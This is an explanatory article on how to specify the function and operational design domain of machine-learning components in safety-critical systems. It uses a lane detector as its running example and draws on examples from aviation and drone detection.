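# Defining what a learning-enabled component must do when it serves many operating situations

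## What a learning-enabled component is and why its function is hard to state

A learning-enabled component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include the lane detector in a car and an object detector in an aircraft. Engineers use the term mostly for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. In *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) explain that designers let a model learn from data because it is rarely feasible to design explicitly for every situation that the surroundings may produce. This also makes the component's function hard to state, because an engineer who cannot list the situations cannot say in full what the component should do in each of them.

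*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) includes in the component the data pipeline that turns incoming data into model inputs, the trained model, and any post-processing that puts the outputs into the form other components need. In practice, practitioners focus on the model. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 of them which properties they test, they named accuracy far more often than any other property.

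An operating situation is a combination of surroundings, objects and system state in which the component must work, for example a wet motorway at dusk with a lorry close ahead. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of operating conditions that engineers design a system or component for, such as motorways in daylight.

A requirement states something that must hold when the system is in use. Requirements engineers often follow Zave and Jackson's scheme, written D, S ⊨ R, where D is the assumptions about the world, S is the specification of what the machine must do, and R is what people want to be true. If the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements follow. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements framework for machine learning systems, starts from this scheme. Requirement decomposition divides R among components so that their separate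 duties together achieve R. In the framework's example, the perception component must always detect a crossing pedestrian, and the braking component must brake whenever a pedestrian is crossing.

A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a test's output is correct. It may be a formula, a second program or a person with an answer sheet. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem in software testing as a situation where verifying the result of a test case is extremely difficult or impossible.

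### The lane-centering example

Automated lane centering steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, class it as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must keep supervising. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, describe an architecture that serves here as the running example. A camera films the road, and a pre-processing step prepares each image. The lane detector, the only component that contains a trained model, finds the lane markings and passes their positions to a lane tracker. The tracker estimates how far the car is from the lane centre. If the current image yields no lines, the tracker can briefly carry them forward from earlier images. A controller turns the estimate into a steering angle.

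Even here, someone must decide where the component begins and ends. Shahbeigi and colleagues draw pre-processing as a separate box, whereas Lewis and colleagues' definition would include it in the component. At the output end, many lane detectors use a network that classifies each pixel as lane line or background, followed by a step that extracts curves from the pixels. The tracker needs the curves, so a component can deliver poor lines even if its network scores very well on pixel classification.

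### From written rules to examples

The steering controller shows how engineers normally get from a requirement to a test. If the car must not swerve abruptly, an engineer can require that the controller change the steering angle by no more than a stated amount per second. A programmer writes a rule that cuts off any larger change, and a reviewer can compare the rule with the requirement. A tester then feeds in a position that calls for a violent correction and checks that the output stays within the limit, using a simple subtraction as the test oracle. The US road-safety agency NHTSA carried out the early part of this process for a whole generic lane-centering system and derived 5 safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements.

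The lane detector is not developed this way. Engineers collect road images, people draw the lane lines on them, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the drawings. Nobody writes a rule for telling a worn line from a strip of tar, so a reviewer has no such rule to compare with the requirement, and a tester checks the outputs against another batch of drawings.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how this change affects the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262 arranges development as a V, which runs down from requirements through architecture to single software units, then back up through the matching tests. Citing Spanfelner and colleagues (2012), they noted that the V assumes a full specification of each component's behaviour, against which engineers can verify every refinement. A training set used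 in place of the specification breaks this assumption because it covers only a subset of the possible inputs. They also assessed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for single software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a trained model. For example, one technique forbids multiple uses of a variable name, but a network has no variable names in that sense.

Salay and colleagues found that much of the V model still applies. Engineers can still state "identify pedestrians" as a requirement, trace it to a hazard, and specify the data to collect. The missing step is the one between the requirement and the data, where a conventional team would write down what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues thought this step might be impossible in principle for perception, since there is evidence that rules capture human categories only partly and that people also need examples. They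 recommended that in such cases the standard stop requiring complete specifications and instead require partial ones, which state properties that correct behaviour must have. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), accepted partial specifications of behaviour and called for complete requirements on the data set instead.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, divide the gap differently, into two missing specifications. They argue that a trained model lacks a requirements specification because developers usually split one collection of data into training and test sets without stating which conditions the data should represent. It also lacks a design specification because engineers cannot set the network's parameters by hand. They propose treating a carefully specified test set as the requirement and a carefully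 built training set as the design. In a small worked example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. This makes the intended conditions explicit, but the test set still specifies the correct output only for the images it contains.

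Kuwajima and colleagues tried to measure how much of conventional quality assurance the gap affects. They checked 366 elements of a standard set of software quality measures against four weaknesses of trained models: missing requirements, missing design, poor robustness and poor transparency. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused problems, but the affected elements include a basic one, the number of incorrect functions. Pedestrian detection might be one function or many, since pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas. Without an agreed list of functions, nobody can count the incorrect ones.

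A newer specification has since appeared, and Hawkins (2025) applied it to machine learning components in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The problem also arises outside cars. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of product security evaluations under the Common Criteria scheme, it remains unclear what a requirement on a classifier should state and how an evaluator would check it.

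### Vague concepts, open surroundings and uneven consequences

Three difficulties lie behind the missing specification, and they call for different remedies.

The concepts in the requirement may lack sharp boundaries. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) looked up "pedestrian" in a dictionary and found a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. They replaced the word with "person", whose definition led them to "human". Each definition relied on another term that itself needed defining.

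The word "visible" makes the lane detector's function hard to state. Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a conventional requirement: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall pass the detected positions to the tracker. But a lorry may hide a line for twenty metres, or traffic may have worn the paint away, and public data sets label such cases differently. According to *Spatial As Deep* (2017), which introduced the CULane data set, earlier collections left hidden and worn markings unlabelled, while the CULane annotators drew them in from context. The annotators for *LineNet* (2018) used the same format for hidden stretches and the ordinary gaps in a dashed line. A lane detector trained on the earlier collections therefore reports paint, while one trained on CULane estimates where the lane runs.

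This difference makes it unclear which component should fill in hidden lines. The tracker already fills in missing lines from earlier images. If the detector does so as well, the tracker receives guesses that look like observations. If each team assumes that the other handles hidden lines, neither component does. Testing is also affected, because an inferred line behind a lorry is correct under one labelling convention and a false detection under another. Labelling mistakes make test results less reliable still. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street-scene data sets, reports that 175 of the roughly 10,000 images in the VIL-100 collection show clear markings but have no labels, so a detector that finds those markings is scored as wrong. Shadows that strongly resemble lane markings cause the opposite problem, and they are common enough that the *Zenseact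 Open Dataset* (2023) gives shaded areas their own class.

Nobody can fully list the surroundings in which a learning-enabled component must work, and more precise wording would not help with that. Kuwajima and colleagues call the varieties of roads, traffic lights and road users uncountable, and note that engineers have no standard way to define the operating environment. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cites automated vehicles that got stuck in fresh concrete or failed to make way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually respond by adding functions, but further rare cases keep turning up.

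Even an obvious operating situation can be slow to appear in public data sets. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviewed 20 of them and found that the first to include a snow-covered road appeared in 2025, with computer-generated images. TuSimple, a data set widely used to compare lane detectors, contains only US highways in good weather.

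An unlisted situation can undermine the way a system's requirements are divided among its components by violating the domain assumptions, the term D in Zave and Jackson's scheme. Suppose road crews have painted new lines and left the old ones in place. The detector correctly reports every marking, the tracker correctly computes a centre from the lines it receives, and the car heads for the barrier. Each component has met its requirement, but the requirements were divided on the unstated assumption that only one set of markings applies at a time. Unlisted situations also limit what a good test score means. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that training and test data from one source resemble each other, but their relation to the data in operation is unknown.

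Even with a complete list of situations and a perfect definition of a marking, some detection errors would matter more than others. Sato and Chen point out that the standard accuracy score treats every line in the image alike. If the detector misses the far line of the neighbouring lane, lane centering is unaffected. If it misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the next one over, the score can be the same, but the downstream software may treat the neighbouring lane's line as the car's own and steer left. They also object to the TuSimple benchmark's fixed tolerance of 20 pixels, because a car can stay centred with a larger error if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. That presumably holds when the errors on the two sides cancel, since shifting both lines the same way would move the computed centre. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that a system may tolerate isolated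 misses, but a run of them can take the car out of its lane.

This means that "keep the car in its lane" does not decompose into one accuracy figure for the detector. The tolerable error depends on the road, the traffic and how well the rest of the system can compensate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore asks engineers to consider redundant components and human oversight before they allocate a safety requirement to the learned part. *The missing link* (2021) cites one derivation that starts from a car's duty to stop for a crossing pedestrian and ends with a 50-centimetre limit on the detector's position error, but it found no general method in that work for deriving one from the other. For testing, the oracle must account for which line belongs to the car's own lane and how the controller will respond to an error, so part of the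 evidence must come from the assembled system. Lewis and colleagues sorted 80 groups of quality attributes and judged 44 of them testable on the component itself.

### What machine learning adds

A hand-coded lane detector would face all of these difficulties. In the design method of Hartsell and colleagues, an object-detection component can have both a conventional and a learned implementation, and both must meet the same functional requirements, so a vague requirement is a problem for both. Delseny and colleagues accept that any non-mathematical definition is ambiguous, but argue that the problem is more pronounced with machine learning because a concept such as "human" is so far removed from the pixels of an image. Kuwajima and colleagues state that the open environment is not directly related to machine learning. Some of the association arises from how engineers choose where to use learning.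 In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the impossibility of programming a function as one of two reasons for using machine learning in critical systems, so learned components are concentrated where specifications were already weak.

Learning does make some decisions harder to review. A programmer has to decide what the software does when a lorry hides a line, and a reviewer can find that decision in the code and object to it. With a trained model, the outcome depends on how the annotators habitually labelled such cases, possibly without anyone on the safety team noticing. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the data set is part of the specification and must meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as the written part.

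Trained models also normally make some errors. Salay and colleagues advise engineers to assume that a model will fail from time to time, and warn that its measured error rate is only a statistical estimate. Hardly any model could meet a requirement that the detector "shall detect lane markings" if the requirement specifies no error rate. Training twice on the same data can produce different networks, and Kuwajima and colleagues stress that a small change to the data can alter the whole model. Retraining the detector to handle worn paint may therefore change how it handles fresh paint, so earlier test results do not automatically apply to the new version.

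The training set is finite, and Hartsell and colleagues warn that the component may produce a wrong output in a situation outside that set without the rest of the system detecting the error. In the lane-centering chain, for example, a controller that receives only an estimated position will follow a falsely detected lane line just as it would a real one.

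## Writing down what the component must do

A function statement states in writing what a component must deliver, to which consumer and under which conditions. "Detect lane markings" is incomplete because it does not specify whether the detector should report only visible paint or also estimate hidden lines.

Engineers have little published guidance on writing better requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found that even AMLAS, which sets out what a team must demonstrate about a learned component, gives no detailed method for structuring a clear requirement or judging whether it is adequate. They also found that most research on requirements for machine learning leaves out the system around the model, which is a reason to start with whatever uses the component's output.

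### Four decisions behind "detect lane markings"

The writer of a function statement has to decide what the component outputs, who uses that output and why, what the concepts mean, which errors matter, and what the component does not have to do.

The lane detector's output goes to the lane tracker and ultimately supports steering, so the tracker needs the left and right lines of the car's own lane, as curves in road coordinates, rather than every painted mark in the image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists what engineers should specify at such an interface: the meaning of each item, the coordinate system, the units, the period for which the output holds, how it expresses uncertainty, and how unknown or ambiguous observations are treated. The list is meant for networks that feed explicit reasoning software,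 but a lane tracker needs the same information. For example, the tracker cannot use a line position of 1.7 unless the interface defines whether that means metres from the camera or from the car's centreline. It also needs the time of the image, because a car at motorway speed covers about three metres in a tenth of a second.

The concepts to define here are "lane marking" and "visible". If the team asks only for visible paint and leaves hidden stretches to the tracker, "visible" needs a test that someone can apply. For example, a marking could count as visible if at least two of three trained annotators, working separately from the single image, draw it in nearly the same place. Some vagueness remains, but other teams can repeat this procedure instead of interpreting "visible" in their own way.

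The writer cannot use accuracy alone to decide which errors matter. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, compare an output's error with separate limits for accuracy, the requirement and safety, so an output can be inaccurate but good enough for the system, or accurate but unsafe. The consequences of an error also depend on the surroundings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one. The exact limits for the lane detector have to come from the vehicle's requirements, but the writer can already rank the errors. Reporting a wrong line as the edge of the car's own lane is the worst, followed by a run of missed lines and then a single miss.

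A complete statement also lists what the component need not do. The lane detector need not report arrows, stop lines or the far edges of other lanes, and under the definition above it need not fill in hidden stretches of line. If the car depends on an excluded function, another part of the system must be responsible for it. For example, if the detector leaves out hidden lines, the tracker's function statement has to include them and say how far the tracker can go without a new observation.

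With these decisions made, the function statement might read:

> For each camera image from a motorway in daylight, the lane detector shall send the lane tracker the visible left and right markings of the car's own lane. It shall give each marking as a curve in metres relative to the car, with the time of the image and a confidence value. If it finds no marking on one side, it shall report that side as empty. If it finds two candidates for one side, it shall report both, with their colours, and raise a conflict flag. It need not report other lanes' markings, arrows or stop lines, or fill in hidden stretches of a marking.

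### Worn paint, roadworks and snow

Under this statement, the detector must find worn paint if the annotators can still find it. If they cannot, "empty" is the correct output and a tester should not count it as a miss. The car still needs steering, so the team has to decide how long the tracker may continue without a line and when the system must hand control back to the driver. The requirement "Detect lane markings" would have hidden that decision, because an empty output would have counted as a detector failure.

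Roadworks are harder because a detector can locate an old line correctly and still send the car out of its lane. Smith and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that leave out temporary and removed markings. They add that such roads can confuse even experienced drivers.

The team has at least three ways to handle two sets of lines. It can require the detector to pick the valid set, in which case annotators must know the local rules and label each line as valid or not. It can have the detector report both sets and another component choose between them, perhaps by colour in countries where temporary lines are yellow. Or it can exclude roadworks from the operating conditions and require the detector only to recognise them. The statement above uses the second option, so it is incomplete until the tracker has a rule for choosing. Until then, the tracker should not compute a lane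 centre while the conflict flag is set.

"Snow" covers two situations that call for different outputs. Falling snow blurs the image but leaves the paint in place, so the detector should report the same lines as in clear weather, up to some density of snowfall. Snow on the road covers the paint, so the correct output is "empty", and the danger is that the detector reports the edge of a wheel track as a line. A team that wants the car to stay centred on a snow-covered road needs the lane's position rather than its markings, so it would have to write a different function statement based on other evidence, such as kerbs, wheel tracks or a map.

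### What each form of statement leaves undecided

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023), Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues consider natural language, user stories, use cases, behavioural diagrams, data and formal methods, and propose a table as a further option. They start from the problem that engineers seldom know a trained model's outcomes in advance, which makes testable requirements hard to write.

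Structured templates restrict natural language to a few sentence patterns. A common set is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, in which "when" introduces a triggering event, "while" a continuing state, and "if ... then" an unwanted condition. The writer must name a condition, an actor and a response. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues have proposed a syntax for machine learning requirements.

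Formal properties use a notation that software can check. A property in Nomos, the language from *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022), combines a precondition on the inputs, ordinary program code that runs the model one or more times, and a postcondition that the results must meet. An engineer can therefore write a property that relates several outputs to one another. The "k" in k-safety is the number of input-output pairs that the property compares, which is 20 in one example for a lunar-lander game.

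| Form | Example for the lane detector | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | "Detect visible lane markings on motorways." | What "visible" means, which lines matter, how many misses are tolerable |
| EARS-style template | "When the camera delivers an image, the lane detector shall report the visible markings of the car's own lane." | The meaning of "visible" and the tolerable error |
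| Table | One row each for worn paint, two sets of lines and lying snow, with the required output beside it | Situations without a row, and combinations such as worn paint within roadworks |
| Formal property | If two images differ only slightly in brightness, the reported lines differ by no more than 10 cm | Whether either output is correct |
| Labelled examples | Road images on which annotators have drawn the lines | The correct output for any other image, and the reason for each drawing |

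None of these forms can replace the others. Prose and templates suit descriptions of the consumer and the exclusions, while a table exposes situations that the team has not yet discussed. Formal properties cover more images than anyone could label, and labels settle cases that a written description cannot. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, give a rule for combining them: each requirement that the system places on the learned part should be covered by a requirement on the model, a requirement on the data, or both. They also ask for numerical performance targets with tolerances and stated bounds on the output.

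### Partial specifications

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* defines a partial specification formally, with a precondition and a postcondition. If F is the function that the component computes, then for every input I:

if I satisfies the precondition, then the pair (I, F(I)) must satisfy the postcondition.

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial specification must allow at least one and may allow many. Both apply to every permitted input, including images nobody has collected, which is their main advantage over a test set.

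The simplest examples concern yes-or-no classifiers. A necessary condition holds for every member of a class, so an object that fails it is not a member. The report's example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. Meeting this condition does not show that an object is a pedestrian, because many other things are also under 8 feet. Meeting a sufficient condition does show that an object is a member, though some members may not meet it. For example, an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair may not fit that description. Together, the two conditions settle the clear cases, and the trained model decides the rest. The conditions hold only "with high likelihood" in the report's wording, so there can be exceptions.

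Necessary conditions for the lane detector can apply directly to its output. The left and right lines of a lane should not cross, and they should be a plausible distance apart. But a minimum distance based on ordinary motorway lanes would reject a correct output in a narrowed roadworks lane. Conditions can also apply across time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* gives the example that an object's class should stay the same from one video frame to the next. Similarly, a lane line should not jump half a metre sideways between consecutive images unless the car has changed lanes.

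Another kind of property concerns how the output responds when the image changes. The 2018 report calls a change g an invariant of the function F if

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I,

which means that the change leaves the output as it was. Moving a pedestrian to another part of the image should not alter the classification, for instance, and neither should adding snow. If the output should change in a predictable way, the property is an equivariant:

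F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)),

where g′ is the matching change to the output. The lane detector needs this second form for geometric changes because its output is a position. If an engineer mirrors the image, the lines should come back mirrored, with left and right exchanged.

The snow example shows why engineers should not copy an invariant from one component to another. A pedestrian detector should still report a pedestrian when there is snow in the image. A lane detector that reports visible paint should give the same output when snow is falling, but not when snow covers the road. The report suggests creating new training examples by using software to add snow to existing images. If a lane-detector team added snow to the road surface and kept the old labels, it would train the model to draw lines where no paint is visible.

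Partial specifications also have what the report calls a grounding problem. A definition of "pedestrian" in terms of legs and torsos can be logically precise, but software can check it against an image only if it can recognise legs and torsos, which are as hard to define as pedestrians. Similarly, software can check that "every reported line lies on the road surface" only if it can find the road surface. But it can calculate the spacing between two reported lines from the output alone. Engineers can therefore enforce properties of the output's geometry much more easily than properties of what the image contains.

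### A standard based on human perception

An invariant needs a limit, since no detector can work in arbitrarily thick fog. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human decisions. If a change to an image does not affect the decisions people make, it should not affect the component's either.

They measured the size of a change with a score, Δv, rather than with settings such as "brightness plus 30%", because brightening helps in a dark image and hurts in a bright one. Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established measure of how much visual information the image retains, so higher scores mean worse degradation. With the help of a published checklist of computer-vision hazards, they chose eight changes that could matter for safety: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, image noise,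 JPEG compression and two kinds of colour shift.

About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants had to choose "car" or "not car". For each change, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, without showing anyone two versions of the same picture. They sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the value at which human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. For frost on photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, that value was 0.84.

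This gives a requirement that a program can check:

accuracy on frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84 must be at least as high as accuracy on the original images.

A companion requirement compares the component's outputs with one another instead of with the right answers, so the test images need no labels. Hu and colleagues measured a range of image changes for this requirement in the same way. Within that range, a change should not make the component alter its predictions more often than a barely noticeable change does.

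Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They find this unsurprising, because the developers had not trained the models on such a wide range of changes. The gaps varied widely. ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% when they added noise to ImageNet photographs. A model for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, fell from 99.36% to 91.33% under changes in contrast.

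The uniform failure is partly due to the strict test. In the ResNet50 example, the statistical margin was about one percentage point, so the model would have had to do that much better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. It was already right on 99.53% of the clean images, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have failed at that margin. The size of each gap and the difference between a model's results on the two requirements are more informative than the verdict. For JPEG compression, one of seven CIFAR-10 models ranked second on keeping its accuracy but last on keeping its predictions the same. A lane detector with that fault could have a good average score even though the lines it sends to the tracker flicker from image to image.

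A lane-detector team could adopt the method but not the thresholds. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues warn that the data are specific to one task and one kind of image. The team would need pictures from its own camera and participants who mark lines instead of choosing between two words. Measuring people takes fairly little time, at least for the original task, where 5,000 judgements at 0.2 seconds each come to about 17 minutes of viewing per change. But the team must first define its concepts, because people can often say where the lane runs behind a lorry even though they can't see paint there.

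The requirement also sets no minimum standard, because it compares the component only with itself. In a small illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original images and two of six altered ones, so it passes with 33% accuracy on both. A lane detector that misses worn paint in clear weather could meet the requirement by missing it just as often in frost. The eight changes also degrade the image without changing the scene, so they do not test how the component performs when snow covers a line or a road crew paints a second one.

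### Labels as a specification

When teams can't describe the required output in words, they rely on labelled images. A label drawn on an image of a half-worn line settles what the detector should output for that image, which most sentences can't do. Mattioli and colleagues, in agreement with Delseny and colleagues, suggest that such data count as requirements. If so, mistakes and disagreements in the labels are specification errors.

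Disagreement between annotators often starts with the instructions. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observe in *Revolt* that comprehensive labelling guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that workers interpret a concept differently when its guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous. The usual quality controls, such as screening workers or detecting poor work, do not solve this, because careful annotators can still have different ideas of what counts as a lane marking.

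A single annotator's idea of the concept can also shift. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. Someone who has labelled several hundred road images may begin to accept fainter lines than at the start, even though the instructions haven't changed. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite this work as showing that people who labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

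If those labels served as the test oracle, a model that reproduced a person's first set perfectly would score 81% against the second, so a requirement of 95% accuracy would have no clear meaning. The figure does not apply to lane markings, where annotators draw curves instead of sorting pages, and a raw agreement rate does not distinguish careless mistakes from a change in how the annotator understands the concept. Still, a team has good reason to measure its own annotators' consistency before setting an accuracy target, by having them relabel some of the same images a few weeks later.

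As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling, which lets people group related examples as they work so that their earlier decisions stay in view. Across five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, they found that people labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling. For the lane detector, the safety team could also use groups such as "worn but traceable", "covered by snow" and "old line beside a new one" to see which cases the function statement has not yet settled. Consistent labels can still be unsafe. If annotators all trace the removed lines in roadworks, a detector trained on their labels would learn to report those lines as lane edges.

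### Whether a specification defeats the purpose of machine learning

Engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can specify the function. Smith and colleagues argue that if a problem could be specified, a machine learning algorithm might not be necessary or useful. Hu and colleagues accept that the lack of a specification is why people turn to machine learning, but maintain that verification still needs requirements.

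The objection is sound for recognition. Nobody can write the rule that leads from pixels to lane lines, and any attempt to put it in a function statement would fail. But an engineer can often check an answer without knowing how to produce it. For example, a program can reject two detected lane lines that cross.

Partial properties can therefore rule out some dangerous behaviour without defining the whole function. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* gives the example of a car that must plan more cautiously around pedestrians, because they move less predictably than objects that only obey physical laws. When the trained classifier is unsure, a programmed rule treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule would be far too cautious for constant use, but as a fallback it guards against the more dangerous mistake of missing a pedestrian, and it needs only a height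 measurement. The report also notes that a safety requirement is sometimes easier to specify than the full function. To avoid a collision, for example, a car may only need to detect an object, without identifying it.

Properties about spacing, crossing and sudden jumps are not enough for the lane detector, because a detector that never reports a line satisfies all of them. The team therefore also needs a requirement to find the lines that are there, and testing that requirement again depends on labels and a definition of "visible". Writing a property down also does not ensure that the model satisfies it. Tests can only sample the images to which the property applies, although a check during operation can catch violations as they occur.

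Some dangerous outputs also satisfy every property in the partial specification. The removed lines in roadworks can be parallel, a normal lane's width apart and steady from one image to the next, so none of the geometric checks would reject them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable, but acknowledge that it is hard to define how much is enough, and expect monitoring during operation to cover what is missing. A team can find some of the gaps by listing the outputs that would endanger the car and checking whether its written properties would reject each one. For the rest, it needs labelled tests or another component that can catch the error.

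## Listing the situations the component must handle

The function statement for the lane detector applies to "a motorway in daylight". That phrase covers low winter sun, drizzle and pale concrete, and a detector may work in some of these conditions and fail in others. The team needs a list of the conditions it covers, which is the component's operational design domain (ODD). They usually start from an existing list for the whole vehicle, and much of the work is adapting that list to the component.

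### From the system's domain to the component's

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe an approach from an industry effort to draft a standard for machine learning in aviation. They begin with the operating conditions for the whole product and allocate them, like other requirements, to a subsystem, then to the component, then to the trained model. Aviation engineers use "operational domain" for the system's conditions and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those at the levels below. The ODD at each level may equal the system's operational domain, cover only part of it, or extend beyond it to make the component more robust. Its parameters describe the surroundings (such as air temperature), the system's state (such as altitude), and the system's health (such as whether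 it must keep working after a sensor fails).

Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft must work. A learned component handles takeoff only, so its ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The component must still handle the other takeoffs, so its pre-processing must keep those inputs away from the model, and another function may have to take over. A lane-detector team would face the same problem if the vehicle's ODD included concrete motorways but the team had collected images only of asphalt.

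The example's ODD also contains two errors. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so unless the design excludes these aircraft, the component will operate at speeds that nobody specified. A simple speed check would reveal this. The other error, leaving out air temperature, is harder to find. On a warm day, an ordinary-looking pair of altitude and speed values can require a different response. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such inputs, because designers who had known which feature to check would already have made it a parameter.

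The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to define an ODD for a learned component but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, provide tables that a team can fill in to do the allocation. Each row of the system-level table lists an attribute of the scenery, the environment or the moving elements, with its values, their unit and an "include" or "exclude" label. The component's table adds a group for parameters that other parts of the system introduce, and columns for the expected distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them.

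To fill in the component's table, the team goes through the system's attributes and keeps those that matter to the component's function. It converts each one into the quantity the component receives, then adds the sensors' characteristics. Standards, existing data sets and a diagram of the domain may suggest further attributes. Finally, experts check the table for correctness and completeness.

Werner and colleagues tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with separate neural networks for vertical and horizontal advice. The system must work when both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical network needs only the difference between their altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds. Two aircraft could therefore start 10,000 feet apart in altitude and still meet within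 that time, so the component must handle differences from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

The component's table also has a row for the pilot's reaction time, which the system's table lacks. Werner and colleagues set this time to 0 seconds, in line with earlier research. No pilot reacts that fast, but the separate row lets a reviewer find the assumption and object to it. The MLEAP consortium's ODD for the same application has only six attributes. It omits the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could enter the training set. Werner and colleagues' version is more detailed, though they did not test whether the detail makes the component safer. They left the distribution column blank for every attribute that varies, because nobody had collected the data yet.

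### What "light rain" means to a camera

In the collision-avoidance system, a short calculation converts one altitude range into the other. The conversion is much harder when the input comes from a camera. Suppose the vehicle's ODD includes light rain, which the team defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. The lane detector receives an image, not a rainfall rate. In that image, drops on the lens or windscreen may blur part of a line, wet asphalt may reduce the contrast of the paint, and low sun may cover the road with glare.

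None of these effects depends only on the rainfall rate. The number of drops also depends on the wipers and the car's speed, and glare depends on the direction of the sun. Spray from a lorry can hide the lines after the rain has stopped. A test drive in light rain might therefore produce almost perfect images, while a drive on a wet road in dry weather might produce very poor ones. If the component's ODD lists only "light rain", nobody can tell which of these images the detector must handle.

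Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) made this conversion in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* for a ground-based camera used to detect drones near sensitive sites. Domain experts first wrote operational scenarios. In one, a drone half a metre wide approaches from the left at one metre per second on a clear winter afternoon. The scenarios led to a system ODD in everyday terms, including the type and size of drone, the kind of area, the time of day and the lighting. The component's ODD describes the images instead.

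| Example | Condition for the system | Condition for the component |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (Werner and colleagues) | Both aircraft between 10,000 and 66,000 ft | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 ft either way |
| Drone detection (Belcaid and colleagues) | Drones from 0.5 to 1 m in size | Objects of 20 to 400 px² in the image |
| Drone detection (Belcaid and colleagues) | Sunny to slightly cloudy | Mean image brightness within a set range |
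| Lane detector (illustration) | Light rain | Limits on the area that drops cover, on the contrast between paint and road, and on the area of glare |

Belcaid and colleagues found a fault in their data with the help of the image-level list. They required drones to appear evenly across the image, but 70% of those in their original data set were in a narrow area at the centre. A model trained on these images could learn to detect drones there and miss one that entered from the side. A check against drone type, area and time of day would not have revealed the problem. The team cropped and recombined images to spread the drones out, and this and other changes more than tripled the size of the data set.

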